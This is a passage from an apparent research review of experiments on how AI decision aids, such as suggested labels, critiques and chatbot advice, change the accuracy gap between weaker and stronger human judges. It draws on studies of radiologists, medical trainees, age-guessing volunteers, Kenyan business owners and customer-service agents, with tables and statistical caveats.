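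The narrowing of 12 points is suggestive but not statistically significant. Its standard error is about 7 points because few people worked without help. An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which 159 people alternated between blocks with and without a timer, does not support it. Those who worked alone scored 59 percent with the timer and 58 percent without it, so there was no gap for the AI to narrow. However, people who had worked with the timer kept up their faster pace without it, which may have hidden the effect of time pressure.

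Asking rushed people for an answer first reduced their over-reliance from 59 to 44 percent, but they took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41. At that pace, they would complete about 22 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 29, and their scores were not significantly higher. The slower pace might be more acceptable to a developer who needs every label to be right than to one who needs many labels.

These times also allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy a hurried rater might lose by reading a checklist. In the main experiment, people without help took 86 seconds per puzzle without the timer. With it, they took 44 seconds and scored 15 points lower. If accuracy fell evenly with time, spending ten seconds on a checklist would lower accuracy by between 3 and 4 points. In the earlier experiment, people lost about 20 seconds per puzzle but no accuracy, so the loss could also be close to zero.

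The effect of time pressure depends on when it occurs. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others, who asked people to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Shortening the time for the final decision usually made people rely on the AI less, perhaps because they kept the answer they already had. A design that prevents hurried people from copying bad advice might therefore also stop them from accepting good advice. Rastogi and others found that giving people more time reduced anchoring on the AI's suggestion.

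Some of the evidence on time pressure outside the laboratory is self-reported. In a study by Hao-Ping Lee and others, described in Communications of the ACM, people who use AI said they relied on it more when they were short of time or knew little about the subject. If annotators do the same, those least able to notice a mistake will also rely most on the aid.

The alien puzzle study excluded some of the people who would have struggled most. In the main experiment, 75 of the 403 recruits failed the practice questions, and the researchers removed another 12 for answering very quickly or getting distracted. The screen also showed everything needed to solve each puzzle, so the experiment did not test how rushed raters decide whether to spend time searching for evidence, as they must when checking a historical claim.

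### People who habitually over-rely

Swaroop and colleagues also divided the people who had AI help into two equal groups by how often they followed bad recommendations. The group that followed them less often scored higher than both the AI alone and people without help. Under time pressure, the other group also scored higher than people without help, but not significantly higher than the AI alone. Part of the difference between the groups is automatic, because following bad recommendations lowers a person's score. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison, grouping people by their behavior in the first half of the session and scoring them on the second half, and found much the same pattern.

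The most useful result for designers comes from the group that received a random mixture of help under time pressure. On hard puzzles, the over-reliers scored 55 percent when the advice came first and 70 percent when they had to answer first, while the others scored about the same either way. Having to answer first therefore narrowed the gap between them by helping the people who were most easily misled. But this was an exploratory analysis of roughly two dozen over-reliers, and on easy puzzles answering first only slowed them down.

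Need for Cognition did not significantly predict who over-relied. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the puzzles were enjoyable enough to engage people who usually avoid hard thinking, or that a few survey questions measured personality too imprecisely. A person's behaviour on the first few dozen items may predict over-reliance better than a questionnaire does. In the meal experiment, the group with high Need for Cognition copied bad advice more often, so dividing people by personality would have misidentified who was more likely to over-rely.

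### Support adapted to the individual

If some people need a pause and others need encouragement to use the advice, a system could try to match the help to the person. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built for a task in which people chose exercise programmes for fictional patients. The researchers first gave 142 participants randomly varied help, including full recommendations, explanations without a recommendation, and advice on request. An algorithm then learned from these records which help worked best in which circumstances. According to Harvard SEAS, the engineering school where the researchers worked, the system takes account of a person's skill, their Need for Cognition and the AI's confidence.

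The records showed that people low in Need for Cognition rarely asked for advice when it came only on request. An optional help button could therefore widen the gap, because the people who most need advice rarely press it. This fits the meal experiment. It also suggests that the button, which counted there as a mild form of forcing, lets some people avoid the aid.

In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the version trained to maximise accuracy did better than fixed forms of support, for people both high and low in Need for Cognition. Adapting the help therefore benefited the high group without harming the low group, although one group may have gained more, which would have widened or narrowed the gap between them. Another version, trained to help people learn the task, taught them more than the accuracy version did, but only for the low group in the first experiment.

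Some of the gain in accuracy may have little to do with personality. A system that withholds advice when the AI is unsure will prevent some over-reliance, whoever uses it. Comparing the full system with one that adjusts only to the AI's confidence would show how much the personal information adds. This matters to developers because they can obtain the AI's confidence without giving their annotators a personality test.

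Apart from the work in *Communications of the ACM*, most research on adaptation looks at how people behave towards the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that imposing pauses according to a user's current trust reduced over-reliance. It measures how often people switch to wrong advice and how often they fail to switch to right advice, which correspond to *b* and 1 − *a* in the acceptance model. Trust can change from one item to the next, so a system that adapts to it does not have to label anyone permanently as a weak evaluator. Cau and Spano studied loan decisions and recommend matching the style of an explanation to the person's traits and the task.

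Adaptive systems may also change the behaviour they measure. In *Personalising AI Assistance Based on Overreliance Rate in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) found signs that people learn different ways of using AI depending on the help they have already seen. An annotator may start to copy suggestions after ten good ones in a row, or start to ignore the advice after ten pauses. The system would need to keep checking its estimate of each person.

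### Which aids changed the gap

| Aid | Groups compared | Change in the gap | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced designs instead of immediate advice | High and low Need for Cognition | Wider by 3 to 6 points | Within the range of chance |
| Questions about an AI's plan | People with different survey traits | No clear change | Tested directly, but with a small sample |
| AI advice instead of no help | Rushed and unhurried people | Narrower by 12 points | Random assignment, but not significant and absent from an earlier experiment |
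| Answering first instead of seeing advice first, on hard puzzles | Rushed over-reliers and other rushed people | Narrower | Exploratory, with few people |
| Adapted support instead of fixed support | High and low Need for Cognition | Unclear, though both groups gained | Two experiments, the larger with 964 people |

None of these experiments tested a checklist or a scoring rubric, and none shows that an aid that takes effort to use makes weaker evaluators less accurate. The results do suggest that a developer should find out what mistakes its weaker annotators make before requiring them to pause. A pause may help if they copy bad advice, but if they overlook good advice, they need a reason to read it.

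## Decision-aid experiments that tested each person with and without help

The most direct way to measure how an aid affects a particular annotator is to have that person work with and without it. Researchers have done this mostly with doctors reading medical images and volunteers judging photographs. These people were not evaluating AI outputs. Their aids were mainly suggested labels or probabilities, so the results apply best to annotators who see a model's verdict.

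### What testing the same person twice adds

When each person makes many judgments with an aid and many without it, the unaided scores show how skilled that person is, and the difference between the aided and unaided scores estimates the aid's effect on that person. Stable traits, such as a habit of caution, affect both scores, so they largely cancel out of the difference.

The estimates are still noisy when each person judges only a few dozen items. Using the same items with and without help removes differences in difficulty, but people may remember their earlier answers.

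The chest X-ray experiment mentioned earlier used both approaches. In one part, 107 radiologists each read 30 cases with an AI's predictions and 30 different cases without them. In another, 33 radiologists read the same 60 cases in both conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) checked whether the radiologists were remembering the AI's predictions in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists' answers moved towards a prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

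### What predicted who gained on chest X-rays

The 140 radiologists in these two groups worked on 324 cases. For each X-ray, they gave the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as a broken rib or fluid around the lungs. The researchers treated the average judgment of five chest specialists as the correct answer and measured how far each radiologist's answer was from it.

The AI's average effect on error was close to zero, but individual effects ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a reduction of 1.4, even after the researchers shrank the estimates to allow for chance. These numbers look small because most findings are absent from most X-rays, and radiologists rarely make large errors when a finding is absent. But without AI, the middle half of radiologists fell within a range of only about 2 points in average error, so a change of 1 point could move someone well up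 or down the ranking. On whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

Part of the harm was an increase in false alarms. Estimated sensitivity, the share of real findings that a radiologist detects, rose for every radiologist, by between 1.9 and 11.8 points. The estimated change in specificity, the share of absent findings correctly ruled out, ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 3.1.

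The researchers then tried to predict who would gain, using each radiologist's years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. They fitted a model on half of the radiologists and tested it on the other half. Those with the higher predicted benefit reduced their error by 0.07 points, and those with the lower predicted benefit reduced it by 0.09. Dividing the radiologists instead by the effect estimated for each of them gave an average gain of 0.47 points in one half and an average loss of 0.36 in the other.

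The prediction was useless in this sample, but the study could have missed a moderate relationship. If the errors in the two group estimates were independent, the margin of error on their difference would be about 0.45 points, more than half of the 0.83-point difference that a perfect predictor would have produced.

Unaided skill did not reliably predict benefit either, once the researchers measured skill and benefit on separate cases. The relationship between them across five bands of skill was not linear.

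| Unaided error on other cases | Reduction in error with AI | 95 percent confidence interval | Error with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.3 | −0.7 to 0.2 | 8.0 |
| Low | −0.2 | −0.4 to 0.0 | 8.6 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 10.2 |
| High | 0.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 12.0 |
| Highest | −0.4 | −2.2 to 1.1 | 14.9 |

Only the middle group of radiologists clearly gained. The estimate for the weakest radiologists is so imprecise that the AI could have raised their error by 2 points or lowered it by 1. The middle group also gained most in Seufert's experiment with hints, but the pattern among the radiologists may be due to chance.

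The last column shows that radiologists who were better without AI were still better with it, so a hospital could not expect the AI to turn its weakest readers into its strongest. The gap between weaker and stronger readers could still have narrowed a good deal without anyone changing rank.

### When the aid is wrong

The AI's accuracy on a case predicted its effect on the radiologist's error much better than anything known about the radiologist. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the truth, it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which was very rare, it increased their error by 16.8 points.

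The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Radiologists improved by 2.7 points when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too low, and got worse by 2.9 points when it was too high by the same amount. The researchers warn against inferring a psychological mechanism from this difference, because the cases the AI overestimates may differ in other ways from those it underestimates.

Nurses' performance also depended on the AI's accuracy. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary by the researchers who ran the experiment, describes how 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated their concern about intensive-care patients. They distinguished emergencies from other cases 53 to 67 percent better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 percent worse with the most misleading ones. A fall of more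 than 100 percent means they were more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies. The algorithm had trouble with some cases that nurses found easy on their own, so its bad predictions led them to misjudge cases they would otherwise have got right.

The researchers who studied the radiologists recommend measuring each person's response to the AI on realistic cases before deciding who should use it. Testing annotators this way would cost much less than testing radiologists.

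### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues, whose full experiment included 180 radiologists, investigated why the AI did not help on average despite its accuracy. They found that it was more accurate than nearly two thirds of the radiologists, so most would have done better by copying it. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' answers about 18 percent closer to its own. Seeing a patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen, did reduce their error, by about 5 percent.

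To find the cause, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines evidence by the rules of probability. They described a radiologist's final judgment with the equation

final log-odds = w_AI × (evidence from the AI) + w_own × (radiologist's own log-odds)

The ideal reasoner sets both weights to 1 and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. In the version of the model that best fitted the data, the weight on the radiologist's own evidence (w_own) was 1.10 and the weight on the AI's evidence (w_AI) was only 0.29.

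Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20 percent chance of pneumonia (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's prediction should multiply those odds by eight. The correct odds are then 2 to 1, or 67 percent. A radiologist who gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.29 and their own a weight of 1 would multiply the odds by only 8^0.29, about 1.8, and arrive at 31 percent.

Giving the AI's prediction too little weight wastes information, but it cannot explain why the AI's help made some judgments worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone who makes only this mistake never does worse on average with the AI, because the ideal reasoner would also change every decision they change. The harm came mainly from the radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own impression, although both came from the same X-ray.

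If a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a faint shadow, an AI that detected the same shadow adds little information, but the radiologist may treat its agreement as independent evidence. An annotator can make the same mistake with a critique. Someone who already suspects that a date in the Eiffel Tower answer is wrong may become certain when a model's critique flags it, even if the critique rests on the same poor reason.

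The effects varied with how sure the AI and the radiologist were. The AI helped when its prediction was close to 0 or 100 percent, and when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when its prediction was in the middle of the range, or when the radiologist was already nearly certain that a finding was absent.

Unaided accuracy may have predicted the benefit so poorly because combining evidence is a different skill from reading an X-ray, and a strong reader can double-count evidence as easily as a weak one. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, and the radiologists took about 4 percent longer with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct the mistakes in combining evidence, it is usually better to give a case to the AI alone or a person alone than to a person with AI help.

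### People who know how good they are

In an age-guessing experiment by Caplin and colleagues, 732 participants each judged 160 photographs. A random 493 of them saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs, and the rest always worked alone. The AI was more accurate than about 94 percent of people working alone, and its help raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5 percent. Even so, 68 percent of those who had its help did worse than they would have by copying its estimate every time.

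The participants stated a probability for each photograph, so Caplin and colleagues could compare their confidence with their accuracy. About four in five were overconfident, and average confidence was 10.6 points above average accuracy. The researchers measured each person's calibration by the size of this gap, in either direction.

Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.35 points more from the AI (standard error 0.54). The table shows the gains the regression implies for people one standard deviation above or below average on each measure.

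| | Good calibration | Poor calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| High ability | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

All four groups improved on average with the AI, and the gap between the stronger and weaker groups narrowed. People who were bad at the task and knew they were bad at it improved the most.

Overconfident people were at a disadvantage mainly when the AI was right, because they kept their own wrong answers. Underconfident people did relatively badly when the AI was wrong, because they gave up correct answers. In the acceptance model, overconfidence lowers *a* and underconfidence raises *b*.

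Calibration also affected how much AI narrowed the gap. Caplin and colleagues measured inequality by the interquartile range, the difference in performance between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles. It was 5.84 points without AI and 3.86 with it, a reduction of 34 percent. They calculated that if everyone's confidence matched their accuracy, the range would fall to 2.30 points with AI but hardly change without it, because better calibration alone does not make anyone better at guessing ages.

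Perfect calibration would narrow the gap this much because the least able people were also among the worst calibrated. This is partly arithmetic. If two people both say they are 76 percent sure on average, but one is right 72 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, the first is overconfident by 4 points and the second by 16. When most people are overconfident, the least accurate tend to be the most overconfident, so the people with the most to gain from advice are often too sure of themselves to take it.

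The figure of 2.30 was calculated, not measured in people whose calibration had been improved. The range describes scores predicted from ability and calibration, so it leaves out other reasons people's scores differ. Well-calibrated people may also be more careful in general, in which case teaching others to state their confidence accurately would help less than calculated. The link between calibration and benefit still held after a correction for noisy skill scores, and it also appeared with a different measure of calibration.

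Caplin and colleagues cite studies in which training improved people's calibration, sometimes in less than an hour. Such training could be cheaper for a developer than teaching annotators the subject they are judging. An experiment could test whether it narrows the gap by randomly assigning people to the training before showing them an AI's verdicts.

### Medical students and trainees

Medical students resemble ordinary annotators more than experienced radiologists do. Wang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, asked 120 medical students to choose the right medicine for 20 patients. The students answered alone, read a recommendation and explanation from GPT-4, and answered again. They could choose one medicine or two, and the researchers counted an answer as accurate if it included the right one.

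GPT-4 was right about 74 percent of the time. With its advice, students' accuracy rose from 56 to 77 percent in the group paid a fixed amount, from 67 to 83 percent in the group paid more for prescribing two medicines, and from 66 to 78 percent in the group paid for being right. The pay schemes had made a difference before the advice, but afterward the fixed-pay group and the group paid for being right were almost equally accurate.

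In 38 percent of decisions, the students' first answer did not include GPT-4's choice, and in about nine out of ten of these cases they then added it or switched to it. If weaker and stronger students all accepted GPT-4's choice at this rate, the acceptance model predicts that the gap between them would shrink to roughly a tenth of its size. This prediction is complicated by the fact that students could keep a second answer, and so could accept the AI's choice without giving up their own.

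Wang and colleagues report that more able, more confident and more senior students were less likely to adopt GPT-4's advice. They measured ability on ten separate practice questions, which avoids regression to the mean. However, this result counts advice as adopted only when a student changed their answer to follow it. More able students would have been more likely to agree with GPT-4 from the start, so they would have had fewer answers to change. On a broader measure, which counted any answer as adoption unless the student rejected the advice, ability made no significant difference. The finding is therefore weak evidence that stronger evaluators distrust AI.

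Another experiment tested whether an aid can teach weaker evaluators to use it. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, trained 336 medical novices at a Chinese hospital to tell malignant from benign lung nodules on CT scans. Some saw an AI's annotations during a 25-minute workshop, some had the AI's help while they judged 30 test scans, some had both and some had neither. Each person worked in only one condition, so the results show differences between groups but not which individuals gained.

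| AI in the workshop | AI during the test | Accuracy | Three-person majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% | 73.3% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% | 82.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% | 88.8% |

The AI alone was right on 25 of the 30 scans, or 83.3 percent. Among novices who had its help during the test, those who had also trained with it rejected 15.5 percent of its correct verdicts, compared with 22.8 percent for those who had not. Both groups rejected about two thirds of its wrong verdicts. The training apparently made novices more willing to accept good advice without making them more willing to accept bad advice, which is what a weaker evaluator needs. However, the AI was wrong on only five scans, so the result for bad advice is based on a few cases.

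Novices who had the AI only during the test found 71 percent of the cancers, compared with 79 percent for those who never had it. Their accuracy still rose because they raised far fewer false alarms. In screening, a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm, so reporting only accuracy would have made the aid look better than it was. With a similar aid, an annotator who checks AI outputs for dangerous content could also raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the dangerous outputs.

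He and colleagues also found that the AI improved calibration. The average mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 13.6 points without the AI and 7.6 points with it during the test. But accuracy had risen by 7.7 points, and if most novices were overconfident, that alone would have reduced the mismatch by about as much. The novices may therefore not have become any better at judging their own accuracy.

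### Stronger readers and difficult mammograms

Computer aids for breast screening mark suspicious areas on a mammogram, and researchers have been testing them on readers of different skill for over twenty years. In one British study, 50 professionals read 180 mammograms, 60 of which showed cancer, once with the computer's marks and once without. The original analysis found no significant average effect and no difference in effect between more and less able readers.

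Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data by reader and by case. They scored each reader's skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a reader who guesses scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. They called a cancer difficult if at least half of the unaided readers missed it.

The aid raised the 44 less skilled readers' sensitivity on the 45 easy cancers by 1.6 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). It lowered the six most skilled readers' sensitivity on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). The computer had correctly marked 37 of the easy cancers but only 4 of the difficult ones. A reader who would have spotted a difficult cancer alone may have been reassured by the lack of a mark.

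If the result is right, the aid narrowed the gap mostly by making the best readers worse. Developers have reason to worry about this, because a few strong evaluators may be the only people who would notice a mistake on the hardest items.

The evidence is weaker than it appears from the figures. Povyakalo and colleagues separated the 44 readers from the six after looking at a chart of the estimated effects, and they describe their analysis as exploratory. The estimated loss is based on about 90 readings by those six people.

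They also scored skill on the same unaided readings that served as the baseline, so the loss may partly reflect regression to the mean. Without the aid, the six readers had found 40 percent of the difficult cancers and the others had found 29 percent. If that lead had been pure luck, about 11 points of the 14.5-point loss would have occurred at the second reading with or without the computer's help. Povyakalo and colleagues rejected this explanation because skill scores did not correlate significantly with sensitivity. But the correlation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08), and the six readers did have higher sensitivity on the difficult cases. Some of their lead was probably real, so the true loss could be anything from a few points to most of the reported figure.

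Their model's estimates also differed by kind of cancer. Among cancers originally found at screening, the weakest reader had both the largest estimated gain and the largest estimated loss, at different levels of difficulty. Only one person had a skill score that low, so these extremes provide little evidence about weak readers in general.

### Smaller medical studies by experience

Other breast-imaging studies compare specialists with trainees. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, seven specialists and 13 residents read 70 mammograms with and without a computer's marks. With the marks, the residents' sensitivity rose from 63.1 to 68.2 percent and the specialists' fell from 74.3 to 73.3 percent, so the gap in sensitivity more than halved.

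However, the residents also raised more false alarms with the aid, while the specialists raised fewer. On the combined skill score that Povyakalo and colleagues used, the gap shrank only from 7.8 points to 6.4. Among the residents, the seven with training gained about 7 points on that score and the six without it lost about 3. This is consistent with the aid harming the weakest users, but it could easily be chance, because the groups were small and scores varied widely within each.

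Measuring only sensitivity can make an aid seem to help almost everyone. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested 19 radiologists on mammograms taken before a cancer diagnosis. With the computer's marks, 17 radiologists found more cancers, and the group's sensitivity rose from 32 to 42 percent. But all 19 recalled more healthy women for further tests, and the recall rate for these women rose from 17 to 24 percent. Most of the apparent gain could therefore have come from a greater willingness to call any mammogram suspicious. Similarly, an annotator who flags more answers after seeing a critique will catch more errors, whether or not the critique has improved their judgment.

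People who get help finding a problem may still misjudge it. In *Dedicated computer-aided detection software for automated 3D breast ultrasound*, eight readers had an average sensitivity of 84 percent both with and without the software. Four found more cancers with it and two found fewer. With the software, six readers marked a total of 11 malignant lesions but classified them as benign, compared with four readers and five lesions without it. Similarly, a critique may direct an unskilled annotator to the right sentence without enabling them to judge it correctly.

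Some studies test too few people to show whether the effect of help depends on skill. *Performance of Computer-Aided Diagnosis in Ultrasonography for Detection of Breast Lesions* found a significant improvement for a novice reader and none for an experienced one, but it tested only one reader of each kind, so the contrast could reflect any difference between those two people.

### Why the results disagree

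| Experiment | Accuracy of the aid | How researchers scored skill | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages from photographs | Better than about 94% of users | On 80 separate photographs | Weaker people |
| Chest X-rays | Better than nearly two thirds of users | On separate cases, about 30 for most readers | No clear difference |
| Mammograms, 50 readers | Similar to users or slightly worse at finding cancers | On the same readings as the baseline | Weaker readers gained slightly on easy cases; the strongest lost on difficult ones |

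The studies disagree partly because their aids differed in how accurate they were relative to the people using them. In the age-guessing experiment, almost everyone could gain by deferring to the AI, and the weakest guessers could gain the most. About a third of the radiologists were more accurate than their AI, so deferring to it would have made them less accurate. In the mammogram study, the aid missed most of the cancers that only the best readers could find.

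This cannot be the whole explanation, because in the acceptance model indiscriminate deference narrows the gap whether or not the aid is better than its users, so the radiologists' gap should have narrowed too. But they gave the AI much less weight than they should have, which would make any narrowing small. A study with 140 people and noisy measures of skill could easily have missed it. The finding of "no clear difference" is therefore compatible with weaker radiologists having gained modestly more from the AI.

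The tasks also differed in how much room they left for weaker people to improve. The age-guessing photographs were neither too easy nor too hard, so errors were common and differences in ability were visible. The radiologists judged 15 findings on each X-ray, most of them absent, and even the weaker radiologists were nearly always right about the rare findings. Averaging over all the findings hides differences in skill that might matter on the difficult cases. Annotation work is often more like the X-rays than the photographs, because most AI outputs contain no serious error and the few that do are the important ones.

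The participants also differed. The people guessing ages had no training in the task and no professional reputation to defend, and the researchers told them that the AI was better than the average person. The radiologists received similar information about their AI's performance, but had years of experience that gave them reason to trust their own readings. Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, so the effect of each is unknown.

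To predict how showing a model's verdicts will affect annotators, a developer can first compare the model's accuracy with each annotator's, especially on difficult items. If the model beats nearly all of them on those items, the age-guessing result is the better guide, and overconfidence is the main obstacle for the weaker annotators. If the best annotators beat the model there, the developer should check whether they still catch its mistakes after seeing its verdicts.

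## Evidence from workplaces and business tasks

The aids in the medical and age-guessing experiments mostly gave one verdict at a time. At work, AI advice is often longer and vaguer. The people in the following studies ran businesses, answered customers or studied for a test. They had to choose which AI suggestions to accept, as an annotator does with a critique, though none of them rated AI outputs. The researchers measured profits, customer ratings and test scores, so the studies can show who benefits from AI advice but not who gets better at noticing its mistakes.

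### A business adviser in Kenya

The clearest case of AI assistance widening the gap between people and leaving some worse off comes from Kenya. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as poultry farms, fast-food shops and internet cafés. Half of them could put questions to a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp, which usually answered with three to five suggestions. The other half received a business guide, which only one owner later mentioned.

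Over the next two months, the owners reported their revenues and profits in four surveys. The adviser had no detectable average effect (0.05 standard deviations, 95 percent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose results before the experiment were above the median with those whose results were below it.

| Earlier results | Effect of the adviser, in standard deviations | 95 percent confidence interval |
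|---|---|---|
| Below the median | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Above the median | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |

These effects amount to a loss of about 8 percent for weak owners and a gain of about 15 percent for strong ones. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10 percent and says only that strong owners "may have benefited" by over 15 percent. The evidence for the loss is stronger, because a few strong owners earned far more than the rest, which makes their group's average hard to estimate. The difference between the two effects was 0.27 standard deviations (p = 0.013), or 0.23 in the most cautious of the researchers' main checks.

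Regression to the mean cannot explain this result, because Otis and colleagues compared weak owners who had the adviser with weak owners who did not. However, the owners reported their own revenues and profits. Everyone in the experiment had also already completed three surveys, so the results may not apply to less persistent people.

### Same advice, different choices

Weak owners used the adviser as much as strong ones did. About 88 percent of them asked it at least one question, compared with 84 percent of strong owners, and both groups asked about similar subjects. Otis and colleagues trained a model to tell the groups apart by their questions. It was right on 49 percent of new cases, no better than guessing, and it did no better with the adviser's answers.

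Weak and strong owners reported making different changes to their businesses. Among weak owners without the adviser, 39 percent mentioned discounts or advertising. The adviser raised this share by about 12 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 23). Strong owners with the adviser described more specific changes. One started renting out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another found a new power source to use during blackouts.

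This analysis of the owners' answers was exploratory and does not show that discounts and advertising caused the losses. If the adviser affected only the extra 12 percent of weak owners who mentioned them, those owners would have had to lose about two thirds of their income to lower the group's average by 8 percent. The surveys may have missed many price cuts, or owners who would have cut prices anyway may have cut them further. Weak owners may also have carried out good suggestions badly, perhaps because they had less money to spend on them.

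### Business problems in Argentina

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* reports the opposite pattern among 1,174 adults in Argentina. An AI assistant closed 75 percent of the gap in scores between more and less educated participants. The task was to reply to an email from an imaginary boss, using a short report to work out what had gone wrong in a business and propose a solution. The assistant already had the report, so participants could ask it for a complete answer.

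Of the participants who consulted the assistant, 64 percent pasted its text into their answer in full, and less educated participants were 10 percentage points more likely to do so. More educated participants gave it more detailed instructions and more often combined its text with their own, which may explain why some of the gap between the groups remained. Part of the narrowing may be a ceiling effect, since 21 percent of the more educated participants with AI scored at or near the maximum, compared with 13 percent of the less educated.

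Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, but they still scored 0.20 standard deviations below more educated participants who had also used it. Among people who had asked for help with most of the task, those who worked quickly scored as well on the task as those who took longer, but about 0.67 standard deviations lower on the follow-up questions. The researchers did not control how long people worked, so the slower ones may have been more diligent, but in either case a good pasted answer did not guarantee that the person understood it.

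### Customer service

An earlier study of customer service also found that AI assistance narrowed the performance gap between workers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support agents and found that an AI assistant increased the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. The gain was 30 to 34 percent among novice or less skilled agents and small among the most experienced. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, adds that the most experienced agents' work occasionally declined in quality.

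*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer decline among top performers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The study covered 5,940 customer-service agents with less than a year's experience. About half had an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. The table divides the agents into fifths by their average customer rating (from 1 to 5) in the four weeks before the experiment.

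| Earlier rating | Chats in which agents used a suggestion | Rating before and during the experiment, agents with AI | Estimated effect of AI on rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | 2.18 → 2.98 | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | 25% | 2.88 → 3.15 | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | 22% | 3.27 → 3.41 | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | 18% | 3.64 → 3.67 | −0.02 |
| Top fifth | 18% | 4.01 → 3.85 | −0.28 |

Regression to the mean probably exaggerates the narrowing, because Ni and colleagues sorted the agents by the same ratings they used to measure the change. Agents had about 37 rated chats each in those four weeks, so luck alone would typically shift an agent's average by about 0.3 points, and by more for agents with fewer ratings.

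A comparison with the agents without AI could have corrected for regression to the mean. But the published regression lists only daily changes common to all agents, with no separate trend for each fifth of agents. The estimated effects closely follow the raw changes among agents with AI, as they would if regression to the mean had not been removed. The paper also estimates that using suggestions in every chat would raise the weakest agents' ratings by 2.1 points, which would implausibly put them above the top fifth.

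Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how the top agents worked. Agents handled several chats at once, and the researchers estimate that using the assistant in every chat would make top agents spend 27 percent longer away from each chat, though this could be chance (p < 0.1). More of their customers also came back within ten minutes. Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation for these results because the researchers did not sort agents by either measure, but it remains possible because both measures are related to customer ratings.

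There is stronger evidence that weaker agents used suggestions more often than top agents did. They used them about twice as often, but neither group was very selective. The lowest fifth of agents used 40 percent of suggestions that matched the type of problem the agent later recorded and 37 percent of those that did not, while the top fifth used 20 and 16 percent. In the acceptance model, this resembles two groups that can hardly tell good advice from bad, one of which accepts more of it. However, a match does not prove that a suggestion was right, and using a suggestion may have influenced what the agent recorded.

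### Skill in questioning an AI

In Kenya and at Alibaba, researchers grouped people by past performance at the same work. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) also considered how well people could use AI. In that study, 179 students at a Texas university were asked to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except a language model. On the final test, students with ChatGPT averaged 56 percent and the others averaged 48 percent.

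Students' skill in using AI predicted who gained from ChatGPT (p < 0.05), but grades (p = 0.59) and prior knowledge (p = 0.2) did not clearly predict it. Anand and Idan call this skill AI Interaction Competence and define it as the ability to ask precise questions, check the answers and refine them. Students who knew little about the subject benefited more than others only if they had this skill.

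The paper lists the skill measure among the students' self-assessments in one place but describes it as inferred from behaviour in another. Twenty students without ChatGPT dropped out, compared with nine who had it, so the students who took the final test may have differed between the groups. The subject was also an unusual choice, because people who use chatbots well may find it easier to learn how chatbots work.

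Some of the novices with ChatGPT also received a concept map, which listed the main topics and an order for studying them. They averaged 45 percent, compared with 38 percent for novices without the map, and their scores had a standard deviation of 14 points instead of 22. The rise in the average was only weakly significant (p < 0.10), as was the map's greater benefit for students with little AI skill. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The findings on the map fit Snow's rule that results depend less on ability when someone else sets out the steps.

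### Using advice as given or choosing from it

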